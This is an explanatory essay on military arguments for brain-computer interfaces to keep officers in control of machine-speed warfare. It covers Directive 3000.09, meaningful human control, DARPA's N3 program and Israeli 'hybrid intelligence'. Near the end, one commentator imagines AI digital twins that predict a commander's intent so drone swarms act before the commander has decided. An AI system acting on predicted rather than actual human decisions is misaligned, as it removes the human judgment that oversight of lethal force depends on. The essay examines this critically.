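# Military arguments for neural interfaces to keep humans in control of machine-speed warfare

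## Machine-speed warfare, human control and brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into signals for a machine. Doctors and engineers have built most BCIs for people who cannot move or speak. Some defense agencies expect AI, drones and cyber systems to fight faster than officers can follow on a screen and steer by hand, and they see BCIs as a way for those officers to stay in control.

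Suppose radar at an air base picks up 40 attack drones ten kilometers away, flying at 50 meters per second, about the speed of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. The officer commanding the base's air-defense battery has 200 seconds before they arrive. If a person must look at each track, judge it hostile and approve a shot, that leaves five seconds per drone, with no spare time to deal with misses or a friendly aircraft that enters the area. For 40 cruise missiles flying at 250 meters per second, it would be one second each. Forty drones is not a large raid by current standards. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles, which averages some 170 drones a day.

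A fight reaches machine speed when the time available for each decision falls to somewhere between five seconds and one second. Computers then set the pace of sensing, deciding and acting, and it is too fast for a person to approve each step. Even slow drones can create this pace for one officer if there are enough of them, though twenty officers might be able to manage the same raid. But armies are already short of people for this work. On the attacking side, CSIS counts three to six people behind each strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

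Military writers describe an officer's role by its place in a loop of decisions. An officer *in the loop* must approve each action, so an air-defense battery does not fire on any drone until someone presses a key. With an officer *on the loop*, the battery fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. *Out of the loop* means that no human can intervene. An officer on the loop can in practice be out of it if the weapon acts too quickly. For example, if the battery finishes an engagement in two seconds and the officer needs three to notice a mistake, the officer notices too late to stop it.

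### The observe-orient-decide-act cycle

The loop in these phrases is usually the one that John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist, described in the 1970s: observe, orient, decide, act. At the air base, the radar observes. Orienting means working out what the tracks are, which might be decoys, and whether anything friendly is in the way. Then a person or a machine decides to shoot, and the battery acts by firing. The result changes the situation, and the cycle starts again.

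Boyd cared about relative pace. A side that completes the cycle faster acts while its opponent is still responding to the previous situation, and after a few rounds the slower side is making decisions about circumstances that no longer exist. Militaries therefore want to finish first, and the person in the cycle starts to look like the slow component. The advantage holds only if the faster side has also oriented itself correctly, since an air-defense battery gains nothing from reacting in half a second if it shoots down a friendly aircraft.

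Machines can take over some steps of the cycle and leave others to people. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, measure a machine's autonomy by how much of the cycle it completes without human help, and the degree can differ from step to step. They also consider a weapon's functions separately. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself but does not do its own targeting. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger stays under human control. A description of a weapon as having "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which step the human performs. A description of a proposed brain link also needs to specify the step, because the link might help someone spot a target or send a command sooner without helping them work out what is going on any faster.

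### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the governing US policy. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does, and the Pentagon sometimes encourages that reading. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator input, and it sets out how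 to get one approved. When the 2023 version came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive's categories match the loop terms only roughly:

| Category in Directive 3000.09 | What the operator does | Nearest loop term | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets | In the loop | Not required |
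| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon | Out of the loop, if nobody can intervene | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Even weapons in the semi-autonomous row do not need a human to approve each action. An operator may select a whole group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and leave the weapon to prioritize within the group and time its shots. A general class, such as every tank of a given model, does not count as a group. The officer at the air base could arguably designate the incoming wave once and let the battery fire without further approval.

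The defensive exception matters more because it covers almost exactly the case of the 40 drones. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver for urgent military need. A supervised system can skip that review if it defends a staffed installation against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fires only at materiel (equipment, not people). US policy already lets the officer move from in the loop to on the loop when attacks leave the least time for human decisions, so anyone who proposes a neural link for this job has to explain what it would add.

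Humans exercise their judgment mostly before the shooting starts. The department requires realistic testing, trained operators and legal review. A weapon must complete its engagements within limits of time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the policy describes human judgment as including a person's determination that the weapon will be used carefully and lawfully. The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators," show what the system is doing and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A brain interface on an armed system would presumably have to meet the same requirements.

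US officials chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the officials regard "control" as misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. The US delegation to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons gave the example of an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes a machine recommends. That operator is in the loop but exercises hardly any judgment. A commander who has thought hard about where, when and against what to switch on a defensive battery may exercise a good deal of judgment without approving any individual shot. The example is also a problem for the brain-link argument, because a faster way to approve strikes does not by itself add judgment.

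Critics answer that "appropriate" can cover almost anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department kept the ambiguous phrase from 2012 instead of clarifying it. The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, although cyber operations are a standard example of conflict at machine speed.

The policy is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update, with annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would offset those risks if the new version curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put the existing phrase into law.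 Its draft defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

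A new text would have to define its subject. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS, for example, writes both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It also proposes counting the software that selects targets and directs the drones as a weapon system in its own right. If that software chooses the target, a person who supervises only the drone becomes involved after the choice has been made.

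### Meaningful human control

Much of the international debate instead uses the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have enough information, time and power to be responsible for a use of force. Hardly anyone objects to the standard in that form, but problems arise when people try to apply it.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the UN expert group's 2018 attempt to set out what a weapon's operator needs. The operator should know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law. In the same passage, the group acknowledged that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" both needed further work.

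The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more exact version, which Devitt also sets out, based on the idea of "guidance control" from the literature on free will. A person has guidance control over an action if he or she can reason it through beforehand, can weigh the ethical considerations and change course because of them, and decides through his or her own decision-making rather than someone else's manipulation. That last condition is harder to take for granted when a machine can send signals into the brain than when a person uses an ordinary console.

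Devitt uses archery to illustrate meaningful control. An expert who feels the wind change waits for a lull before shooting, while a novice shoots rashly and hopes. Both release the arrow, but only the expert has meaningful control, because control depends on skill and reflection as well as on who releases the arrow. If the arrow had stabilizers that steered it back to the course the archer set, it would follow human intent in flight without being under human control. Devitt says the same of Tomahawk cruise missiles.

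Much of the dispute is about the point in that flight at which a human has to be involved. Advocates of a ban argue that a weapon which starts an attack unsupervised, in an unstructured environment, cannot judge, as the law of war requires, whether the attack is necessary, who is a civilian, and whether the harm is proportionate. On the other side, Devitt describes a case in which a child walks into the target building after launch, and the weapon can abort, or work out which corner to hit for the least harm, faster than a person could think. That seems better than letting the shot land as planned, but Devitt leaves open whether the weapon is still under meaningful human control, and two people who agree on every technical fact about it could still disagree on that. A brain link is meant to save time for an officer who has only one second per missile.

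### What a brain-computer interface measures

The most common BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers made the first such recording in 1924, and Jacques Vidal proposed connecting brains to computers in 1973. *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (Wang, Jiang and Li, 2025) divides a typical system into four parts. The first acquires the signal, the second processes it to identify what the user intends, the third carries out that intention through a device such as a robotic arm, and the fourth gives the user feedback on how the system interpreted the signal and what it did.

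Scalp signals are faint, typically a few millionths of a volt, and there are few channels to record them on. Designers therefore give the user a task that produces a pattern the computer can recognize, rather than trying to read free-ranging thought. In motor imagery, the user imagines moving a hand or a foot, which changes the rhythms over the part of the brain that controls movement. In another method, the user stares at one of several flickering lights; a light that flickers ten times a second produces brain activity at the same frequency. A third method relies on the P300, a positive wave that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a person sees something relevant to the task, such as the wanted letter lighting up in a grid. In all three, the user chooses from options the designer set in advance. Passive BCIs estimate states such as fatigue or attention instead of taking commands.

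Implants get around part of the problem. The skull and scalp blur together the activity of very large numbers of brain cells, but electrodes in or on the brain are close enough to pick up small groups of cells, or even single ones. Implants require surgery, which carries risks of bleeding and infection, and they can lose signal quality over the years. Electrodes that doctors thread through a blood vessel fall between scalp sensors and these implants. A paralyzed patient may find the risks of an implant worth taking, but they are much harder to justify for a healthy officer with two working hands, which is why the N3 program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, looked for a link that needed no surgery.

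A two-way BCI writes to the brain as well as reading from it, usually by stimulating cells with electric current or, from outside the head, with magnetic fields. Doctors routinely use stimulation, for instance to reduce tremor in Parkinson's disease, but it is a crude way to convey information. It can make a person see a spot of light or feel a touch on the finger, but it is far from being able to show them 40 incoming drones and which to shoot first. Writing also adds a risk. A reading error may send a command that nobody intended, but a device that writes could also influence what the person intends.

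### The military argument and the merger argument

CSIS argues that human operators cannot process the volume of data or keep up with the pace of decisions in a war of massed drones, and concludes that AI belongs at the core of the command software. Supporters of brain links start from much the same premise but also want to improve the human's connection to the machine. Their military argument is that humans need faster links to keep authority over machine-speed warfare. The broader merger argument, which concerns AI in general, is that humans must join with AI, usually through brain implants, to stay in control of it.

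There are two main alternatives to using neural interfaces to keep humans in control. One is for commanders to decide earlier, setting the targets, places and limits before the fight, much as an officer does when switching on a supervised battery. The other is for governments to limit how fast weapons may act, so that people have time to think. Which of the three approaches seems best depends partly on where combat is actually too fast for people, since a remedy for missile defense may be pointless in a campaign that staffs plan over days. It also depends on how many milliseconds a brain signal saves and how much of a command it can carry. Even if the signal is fast and detailed enough, it is unclear whether the resulting act is still the officer's decision.

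## The case for connecting commanders' brains to their machines

DARPA made the official case for brain links in two press releases about its N3 program. *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) announced the program and suggested that it might help people who work with computers "to keep pace with the anticipated speed and complexity of future military missions." *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) named the six teams that would build the devices and included a fuller statement from Al Emondi, the program's manager. Emondi said that drones, AI and cyber operations may cause conflicts to unfold on "timelines that are too short for humans to effectively manage with current technology alone." He said a nonsurgical interface could let mission commanders "remain meaningfully involved in dynamic operations that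 unfold at rapid speed."

Emondi's statement is cautious. It describes what may happen and what DARPA could deliver, and "involved" is weaker than "in control." The 2019 release lists three uses: controlling drone swarms, controlling active cyber defenses, and teaming with computers to multitask during complex missions. It does not mention firing weapons, though a swarm can carry them. Directive 3000.09 would not cover the cyber use.

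In an interview for AFCEA's *Mind Control of Machines Isn't Brain Surgery Any More*, Emondi said he expected the first users to sit in command centers or in the container-like shelters from which crews fly drones. He thought a Navy SEAL coming out of salt water would be a poor choice for a first user. He also wanted operators to command by goal. Instead of telling a drone to climb five degrees and turn right, an operator would say "I want you to go over there," and the drone would work out the maneuvers. That would save a good deal of time, but the saving would come from the drone's software, since the operator could give the same order by voice or by clicking on a map.

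DARPA required N3 devices to read from and write to the brain within 50 milliseconds. Emondi explained that a slower link would feel unnatural, like a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. He did not derive the number from the pace of any kind of combat. Speed was only one of the attractions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA eyes new neural interfaces to connect warfighters hands-free* (2018) described the request to industry as a search for "fast, effective, and intuitive hands-free interaction with military systems." An interface that leaves the hands free could be worth having even if it is no faster than a button.

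### The argument step by step

Other supporters have supplied reasoning that Emondi's statement leaves out. In its strongest form, the military argument goes like this:

1. Combat run by AI, drones and cyber systems will move too fast for people who work through screens and hand controls.
2. A force whose machines wait for human approval will lose to an enemy whose machines do not wait.
3. A force that lets its machines act without approval gives up human authority over them.
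4. Part of the delay in human approval comes from the interface, meaning the time it takes to get information into a person's head and a command out again.
5. Militaries should therefore make the interface faster, so that people can keep their authority without losing the fight.

An officer may believe that waiting for human approval loses battles, but that letting machines act without it gives up human authority. A brain link would let the officer keep human approval but give it faster.

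Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, give a neutral account of why militaries expect combat to become too fast for humans. Sensors and connected devices produce more data than before, and armies want to act on it sooner, which shortens the time for decisions and adds to soldiers' mental workload. Some writers conclude that humans have become the least efficient part of the system. Mantellassi and Madziwa present neurotechnology as one possible way to keep soldiers mentally engaged as decisions speed up, and they add that much of the research is still confined to laboratories in a few countries.

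The argument for brain links works only if a force can tolerate short waits but loses when it waits too long, and if a link can make long waits short. If any wait meant losing, a link would not help, because a person wearing one still needs a few tenths of a second to see and recognize a target, while a computer can react in a few thousandths.

How much a brain link would help depends on how much of the delay the interface causes. At the air base, the officer has 200 seconds to deal with 40 approaching drones, or five seconds each. If the link saved half a second per drone, the officer could handle 44. The link looks most valuable when there is least time for each decision. The cruise missiles leave one second each, so the same saving would double the number the officer could handle from 40 to 80, provided that the officer could judge a missile properly in the remaining half second.

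### The Terminator Conundrum

Pentagon leaders argued in public about autonomous weapons in 2016. That January, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described what he called the "terminator conundrum" in remarks at a Washington event, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). Selva said that the military could already build autonomous vehicles for land, air and sea. The harder question was whether to let them attack. He asked what happens when such a machine "can inflict mortal harm" and has an intelligence of its own, and how anyone would know with certainty what it was going to do.

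The moderator objected that a sea mine already attacks by itself when it detects the right acoustic signal. Selva replied that engineers write the mine's trigger signature in advance and test the weapon until they know exactly how it will behave, whereas a weapon that learns the signature itself is much less predictable. He would let a machine learn a signature and identify a target, but after that, he said, "a human has the responsibility to make the decision to prosecute the target."

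Selva worried about predictability, ethics and the laws of war. That August, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, added a concern about speed in a speech to an Army conference, as Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots* (2016) reported. He had recently seen an Israeli experiment with a tank that detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun automatically, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said. He said other countries would do it, and the United States would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not.

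Once a tank has done everything except fire, a brain link could shorten the gunner's trigger pull. It could not shorten the time the gunner spends checking who else is near the target, unless it also helped the gunner see or understand the scene sooner. Kendall's explanation of why he expected adversaries to be quicker suggests that some of the American delay is this check. He said they would worry less about killing innocent civilians, and that people who worry less about that make decisions faster. He gave no figures for how the waiting time divides between the check and the trigger pull, or for how often a tank that waits would lose.

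Army leaders pushed back at the same conference. General David Perkins pointed out that an artillery shell is already autonomous once it has left the tube, and that the Army deals with this through a lengthy process before anyone fires. His answer supports making the human decision earlier. A Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had never suggested a change of policy. Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, had also raised the problem of faster-deciding rivals, three months before Kendall, although Kendall thought him too optimistic about teams of humans and machines. Scharre's briefing slides, *The Terminator Dilemma*, quote Work on what happens if competitors "go to Terminators."

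Selva returned to the question of responsibility in later remarks, warning against designing systems that "actually absolve humans of that decision" to inflict harm (Garamone, 2017). He also said that the United States must be prepared for other countries or armed groups to violate any convention on autonomous weapons. The dilemma is that American commanders should keep the decision but may face enemies who have handed it to machines.

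US policy already allows weapons to fire under human supervision to defend a base, so the choice there is between supervision and a brain link, rather than between a slow human and a fast machine. That makes the dilemma milder than it seemed in this debate. The dilemma is more serious for attacks on people, which the policy's exception for defensive systems does not cover.

### Machines that respond to intent

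In July 2017, two military scientists discussed brain interfaces at a technology conference held by the news site Defense One. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Studies Weapons That Can Read Users' Mind* reported their remarks and connected them to the dilemma that Kendall and Selva had described. The article contains probably the plainest statement of the military argument: "Instead of slowing the AIs down, make the humans' orders come faster." The reporter wrote that sentence, and the scientists claimed less in their quoted remarks.

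James Christensen, who managed a research portfolio at the Air Force Research Laboratory, connected brain signals with speed. He said that autonomous systems would make decisions so fast that they would have to respond to the operator's intent "as much as overt actions and control inputs." But he also said that humans would remain "on the loop," meaning that they would supervise the machine. Faster orders are most useful to a person in the loop, who has to give an order before the machine acts. For a supervisor, a brain link would mainly offer a faster way to stop or redirect the machine, which Christensen did not discuss in the remarks the article quotes. Much of what he said was about aircraft that would track a pilot's fatigue and attention and adjust to them.

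Justin Sanchez, who directed DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, said a pilot with a direct neural interface would not necessarily need a stick. He said you could "re-map your neural signatures onto the different control surfaces" of the aircraft, or perhaps onto any other part of it. The reporter suggested landing gear or weapons as examples. Sanchez was referring to a test in which a paralyzed volunteer flew a simulated aircraft, and he said nobody had yet explored the wider idea in much depth. The article's opening line, that future troops may pull the trigger with their minds, is an extrapolation from that simulator test.

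The following month *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, published an article that made nearly the whole argument. Its author starts from Boyd's cycle and claims that people observe, orient and decide well but are "output constrained," because turning a decision into a movement takes too long. A pilot may choose a maneuver quickly but then need a complicated series of hand movements to carry it out. A BCI would detect the decision in the brain and start the maneuver before the signal to move reached the pilot's fingers.

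The article also describes gains at the other steps of the cycle. A pilot could see through the aircraft's infrared sensor as if it were a third eye, while AI would combine the incoming data and work out the likely results of each option. The pilot would then choose one. The author treats this as an ethical rule and writes that humans should not give AI responsibility for decisions.

The article's evidence for a slow output is weak. It puts the delay between deciding to react and making the movement at a full second or more, but people can press a button in response to a light in about a quarter of a second, including the time it takes to see the light. The article has a better case with flying an aircraft, which takes longer than pressing a button, although a designer could also shorten the sequence by letting one button trigger the whole maneuver. The article also says that BCIs can already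 translate the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that precedes a voluntary movement. Its example is a prosthetic arm that a paralyzed patient moves through electrodes on the brain. This shows that a computer can decode a movement someone is trying to make, but not that it can detect a pilot's decision before the hand moves.

The division of labor between pilot and AI is also a problem. If AI interprets the situation and ranks the options, and the pilot's choice takes effect as soon as it forms, the pilot may contribute little more than the operator in the US delegation's example who reflexively presses a button. The author's other predictions are far more ambitious. Service members would download the skill of flying an F-35, and the Pentagon would save about $30 billion a year if BCIs cut its personnel and operating costs by 10 percent, a figure the article assumes without deriving.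 The author also cites Elon Musk's hope that merging with machines can keep people from becoming their slaves, which is part of the merger argument rather than the military one.

### Origins in 1960 and 1974

People worried about the interface between commanders and computers long before drone swarms became a concern. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly." He asked readers to imagine directing a battle with the computers of the day. A commander would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer, but the battle would already be over. Almost all the rest of the delay would come from getting the problem into the machine.

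Licklider thought company presidents could usually wait for a briefing but military commanders could not, because it would be "dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes" for a critical decision. He proposed a desk surface on which a person and a computer could both write and draw, a large shared wall display, and speech recognition, since one could hardly take a commander away from work to learn typing. He did not propose electrodes. Engineers have since built all three of his remedies, cutting the delay in his example from a week to seconds or less, so a brain link can save only part of that remaining time.

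Licklider also tracked his own working time and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to preparation, such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures into comparable form. Once he had the graphs, the answer was often obvious. This was one man's record of his own work, as he admitted, but it suggests that a computer helps most by preparing a decision, and that sending the decision is a minor matter. He also conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, ending the partnership after an interim that might last 10 years or 500. That makes him hard to cite in support of keeping humans in command indefinitely.

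Sanchez and Miranda, in *Taking Neurotechnology Into New Territory*, trace DARPA's first research on direct neural interfaces to Licklider's ideas. The agency started that research in 1974 as Close-Coupled Man/Machine Systems and later renamed it Biocybernetics. Daly explains the reasoning for it in the program's closing report, *Close Coupled Man Machine Systems Research*, arguing that "the operator will not be eliminated" however far automation spreads, so any system's performance would depend on how well the operator and the machine communicated. Daly saw a "gross asymmetry in the bandwidth" between them, since a machine could fill any number of displays with data but the operator could reply only through a few limited channels.

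Bandwidth and delay are different problems, though supporters of brain links often conflate them. Bandwidth is how much information a person can convey per second, and delay is how long the first bit takes to arrive. A brain link that detected a commander's order to fire slightly sooner would reduce delay, but directing a swarm of drones would also take bandwidth, because the commander has to specify which drones should go where and what they should do.

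Among DARPA's contractors, a Harvard group worked on a silent typewriter that would read tiny muscle signals in the fingers and thumb, and researchers at the Stanford Research Institute looked for EEG patterns that would reveal which word a person was thinking. The University of Illinois, the only contractor to keep its funding for all five years, studied brain responses to events. The program's best results concerned one of these responses, the P300. Its timing was a good measure of how long a person takes to categorize something, which is useful for measuring decisions but does not make them faster.

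The program never put a working two-way system into a realistic military setting, which Daly called its major unfulfilled objective. He blamed budget cuts and judged that a demonstration would have cost more than it was worth scientifically. Sanchez and Miranda, writing about four decades later, call the early results "marginal" and blame the technology of the time. Later spending makes it harder to blame a lack of money. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a history from about 2023, counts at least 40 of the agency's neurotechnology programs over the preceding 24 years and more than a billion dollars in grants. It credits this work with striking medical advances, including prosthetic arms that convey touch, but finds that basically none of it has become a technology that troops or veterans widely use.

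### Israel's version in 2026

The most prominent recent supporter is Alona Barnea, who heads neurotechnology at the Israeli defense ministry's research directorate. Israel kept her name and department secret until early 2026. In February she told a conference in Tel Aviv that human abilities stay largely the same while technology advances at an extraordinary pace, according to Calcalist's *We are working on using the brain to communicate with drones*. Her answer is "hybrid intelligence," in which part of a system's intelligence is human and part artificial. Her division is studying how drone operators can use brain interfaces, how one person can manage a swarm, and how to build systems that manage other systems.

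The last item on that list may help the swarm more than the brain interface does. If software manages the individual drones, one person can direct many of them with a few orders, however those orders are sent. At the conference, Barnea described brain-machine interfaces as "intuitive tools based on eye movements and muscle signals," which bypass the keyboard without reading the brain.

In a longer interview, Ynet's *Flying drones with your eyes*, Barnea stressed that a commander should not have to let go of a weapon to control a drone overhead, and should be able to use eye movement, hand motion "or even brain activity alone." She said that thinking about moving a hand activates the same neurons as moving it, and that people can learn to give simple commands such as left, right or forward, though this takes training, as flying an F-16 does. She expects many projects in this field to fail.

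Her department is also trying to build digital twins of senior commanders. A digital twin here is an AI system that reasons as a particular expert would, so a soldier could ask a regional commander's twin for advice through a chatbot. The department is already collecting data on how individuals make decisions, including maps of their brain activity. Barnea reports early signs that the method works and expects to spend the next decade on it. A twin could save time by answering many soldiers at once while the real commander is busy. But its answer would be a prediction of what the commander would have said, and the commander might never learn that anyone had asked.

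Barnea insists that people stay in charge, telling Ynet, "AI executes. Humans decide." She compared the relationship to her use of the navigation app Waze, which she usually follows because it is often right but ignores when it is wrong. An officer with one second per missile cannot check the AI's advice the way a driver can look out of the window and see that the road is closed. The comparison therefore works best for slower decisions, where a brain link is least necessary.

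The boldest claim attached to Barnea's work is that it will cut reaction times "from seconds to milliseconds." It comes from a commentator in The Jerusalem Post, a fellow at the Middle East Forum, who argued that the human operator is the bottleneck against a swarm of 500 attack drones. The commentator offers no measurement, and Barnea's published remarks contain no such figure. The commentator also says the interface bypasses the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, although Barnea says the usable signals are there. The digital twins do more than advise in the commentator's version. They predict what a commander intends before the commander has fully articulated it, and the swarm acts on the prediction almost at once. That might take only milliseconds, because the swarm would act before the commander had finished deciding.

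## What defense forecasts say about neurally augmented soldiers

Defense ministries and their advisers have written several long forecasts about soldiers with brain interfaces. The forecasters mostly want soldiers who perform better, and they worry that rival countries will have them first. In five such papers from 2019 to 2026, keeping human authority over machines is never the main reason for the interfaces. DARPA and the Israeli defense ministry, by contrast, present such devices partly as a way to keep people in charge of fast machines.

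### How the forecasters arrived at their dates

Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) made the boldest predictions in *Cyborg Soldier 2050*. They belonged to a Pentagon study group on biotechnology, and an Army research center published their work with a disclaimer that it was not official policy. The group ranked nine abilities by their importance in battle, from situational awareness down to sense of smell, and developed four case studies: enhanced eyes, enhanced hearing, a web of implanted threads that controls the muscles with light, and a two-way link between brain and machine. Expert panels reviewed the research for several months, then 50 specialists met at a workshop to discuss the results and vote on statements about the future.

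The group predicted that specialized operators, including special forces teams, pilots, drone crews and intelligence staff, would be using neural implants by 2030. It expected many more troops to have them by 2050. These troops would control weapons by thought, receive data from drones directly in the brain, and communicate with each other the same way. The group considered all four technologies feasible by 2050 but thought only the brain link would be revolutionary.

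A workshop vote is good evidence of what specialists expect and would like to fund, but much weaker evidence that an implant will work. Emanuel and colleagues chose not to examine how engineers would develop the technology. They wrote that the fundamental challenge for the artificial eye, feeding data from an electronic sensor into individual neurons of the optic nerve, "will be overcome by 2050." They named the kind of interface that would do this but did not explain how anyone would build one.

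*Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint paper by the UK Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank and the German armed forces' planning office, describes several possible futures instead of predicting one. The planners narrowed workshop participants' ideas to 35 factors, such as cost, ethics and military need, and then to 14. For each of the 14, they wrote at least four ways it might develop over 30 years. Software identified consistent combinations of these developments, and a one-week workshop turned seven of them into stories. In one story, an engineered virus kills billions of people, and the survivors need augmentation to withstand it.

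The stories help planners test their policies, but they cannot show when a brain interface will exist, because a story can be free of contradictions and still be very unlikely. The planners' separate technology review is far more cautious than the American study and does not predict that two-way brain interfaces that extend human thinking will arrive by 2050. The main text nevertheless describes a longer-term future in which brain interfaces connect everyone in a headquarters so that they share one picture of the battle. The two official study groups, writing less than two years apart, therefore disagreed about whether the most important device would exist by 2050.

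UK Strategic Command's *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021), a blog post publicizing the British-German work, cited a pig named Gertrude with a computer in her brain and compared the implant's processing power with that of the room-sized computers of 1971. But the main obstacle to a brain link has always been reading and writing the signals, not processing them.

### RAND's war game

Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) asked in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* whether people with combat experience would use these devices if they had them. The three worked at RAND, a research organization that advises the US military. They reviewed the literature, talked to experts and then, in July 2018, ran a one-day game for a small group of scientists, technology managers, and current and former officers.

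RAND gave the players in its game a toolbox of seven imagined capabilities. Two linked people to machines, one to support decisions and the other to control equipment directly. The others were brain-to-brain communication, monitoring of soldiers' mental states, mental enhancement, physical enhancement and faster training. RAND placed early versions around 2030 and advanced ones nearer 2050, but noted that this timeline was for the game and was not an assessment of how mature the technology was.

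The players faced two missions in a city. In the first, they had to clear a building. In the second, which assumed the technology of about 2040, they had to respond to an ambush and evacuate a casualty. Each player had three poker chips for each tool and a mat listing six military functions, such as intelligence, firepower and protection. For each function, players put down chips for the tools they would use, or left the space empty if they preferred traditional methods. They then explained their choices to the group, and two RAND analysts playing the enemy described how they would exploit those choices.

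Players often chose the brain interfaces. The most popular tools were decision support, direct control of machines and physical enhancement, while mental enhancement and training got little use. In the building, players mostly wanted to know at once where their comrades were and who was hurt or frightened, although some doubted that a BCI would do this much better than a radio. Many players with operational experience insisted that a human with a rifle should still do the shooting, because the job needed judgment and accountability. In the ambush, players turned to controlling several drones and robots and treating the casualty. One player suggested that a brain link could give any combat medic a surgeon's expertise.

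These choices show which problems the players wanted solved. They are weaker evidence about whether a BCI is the best solution, because players didn't have to account for surgery, training time or extra weight when they used the chips. In the first mission, RAND also told players to assume that all other technology stayed at its current level, so they were comparing an imagined brain interface with a present-day radio. One player complained that some of the tools were too vague to judge.

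Binnendijk and colleagues picked urban infantry combat because they thought infantry soldiers' tendency to distrust new gadgets would make it a hard test. That makes it useful for judging whether soldiers would accept a BCI, but it is a poor test of the military argument because people clearing a building set much of the pace themselves. The ambush scenario tested that argument better because the enemy had autonomous lethal weapons. These weapons raised doubts about whether a BCI could overcome the time a human decision takes. The game could not resolve those doubts because it recorded which tools players preferred and why, but did not measure how fast anyone could decide.

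The analysts playing the enemy found several weaknesses. An opponent might jam the weak signals that a BCI reads, and one analyst noted that Russia has electronic warfare equipment even in its smallest tactical units. An officer who relied on a BCI to supervise weapons could therefore lose authority over them mid-attack, unless an ordinary control remained within reach. A helmet that blocks the jamming would be heavier and might restrict the wearer's vision. An enemy might also intercept the signals to learn which soldiers are exhausted or afraid.

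### Why the forecasters want brain interfaces

Defense forecasters most often cite better performance as the reason to augment soldiers neurally. Emanuel and colleagues expected neural links to help soldiers find and engage targets and to speed up both attack and defense. The British and German planners called people the "weakest link" in war. The campaign group Drone Wars highlighted that phrase in its critical summary, *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones*.

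Brain interfaces are not always the preferred way to improve soldiers' performance. Casey, Pattyn and colleagues (2025), defense scientists and academics from Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, want soldiers to be more lethal and better able to survive. Their paper, *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*, draws on a session at a 2023 congress on soldiers' physical performance. It examines two technologies in detail, drugs and brain stimulation from outside the skull, neither of which gives a commander a faster way to send an order. *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, also gives drugs a large role. It describes a system that would monitor soldiers' bodies and administer medicines automatically, and that could later give them performance-enhancing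 drugs.

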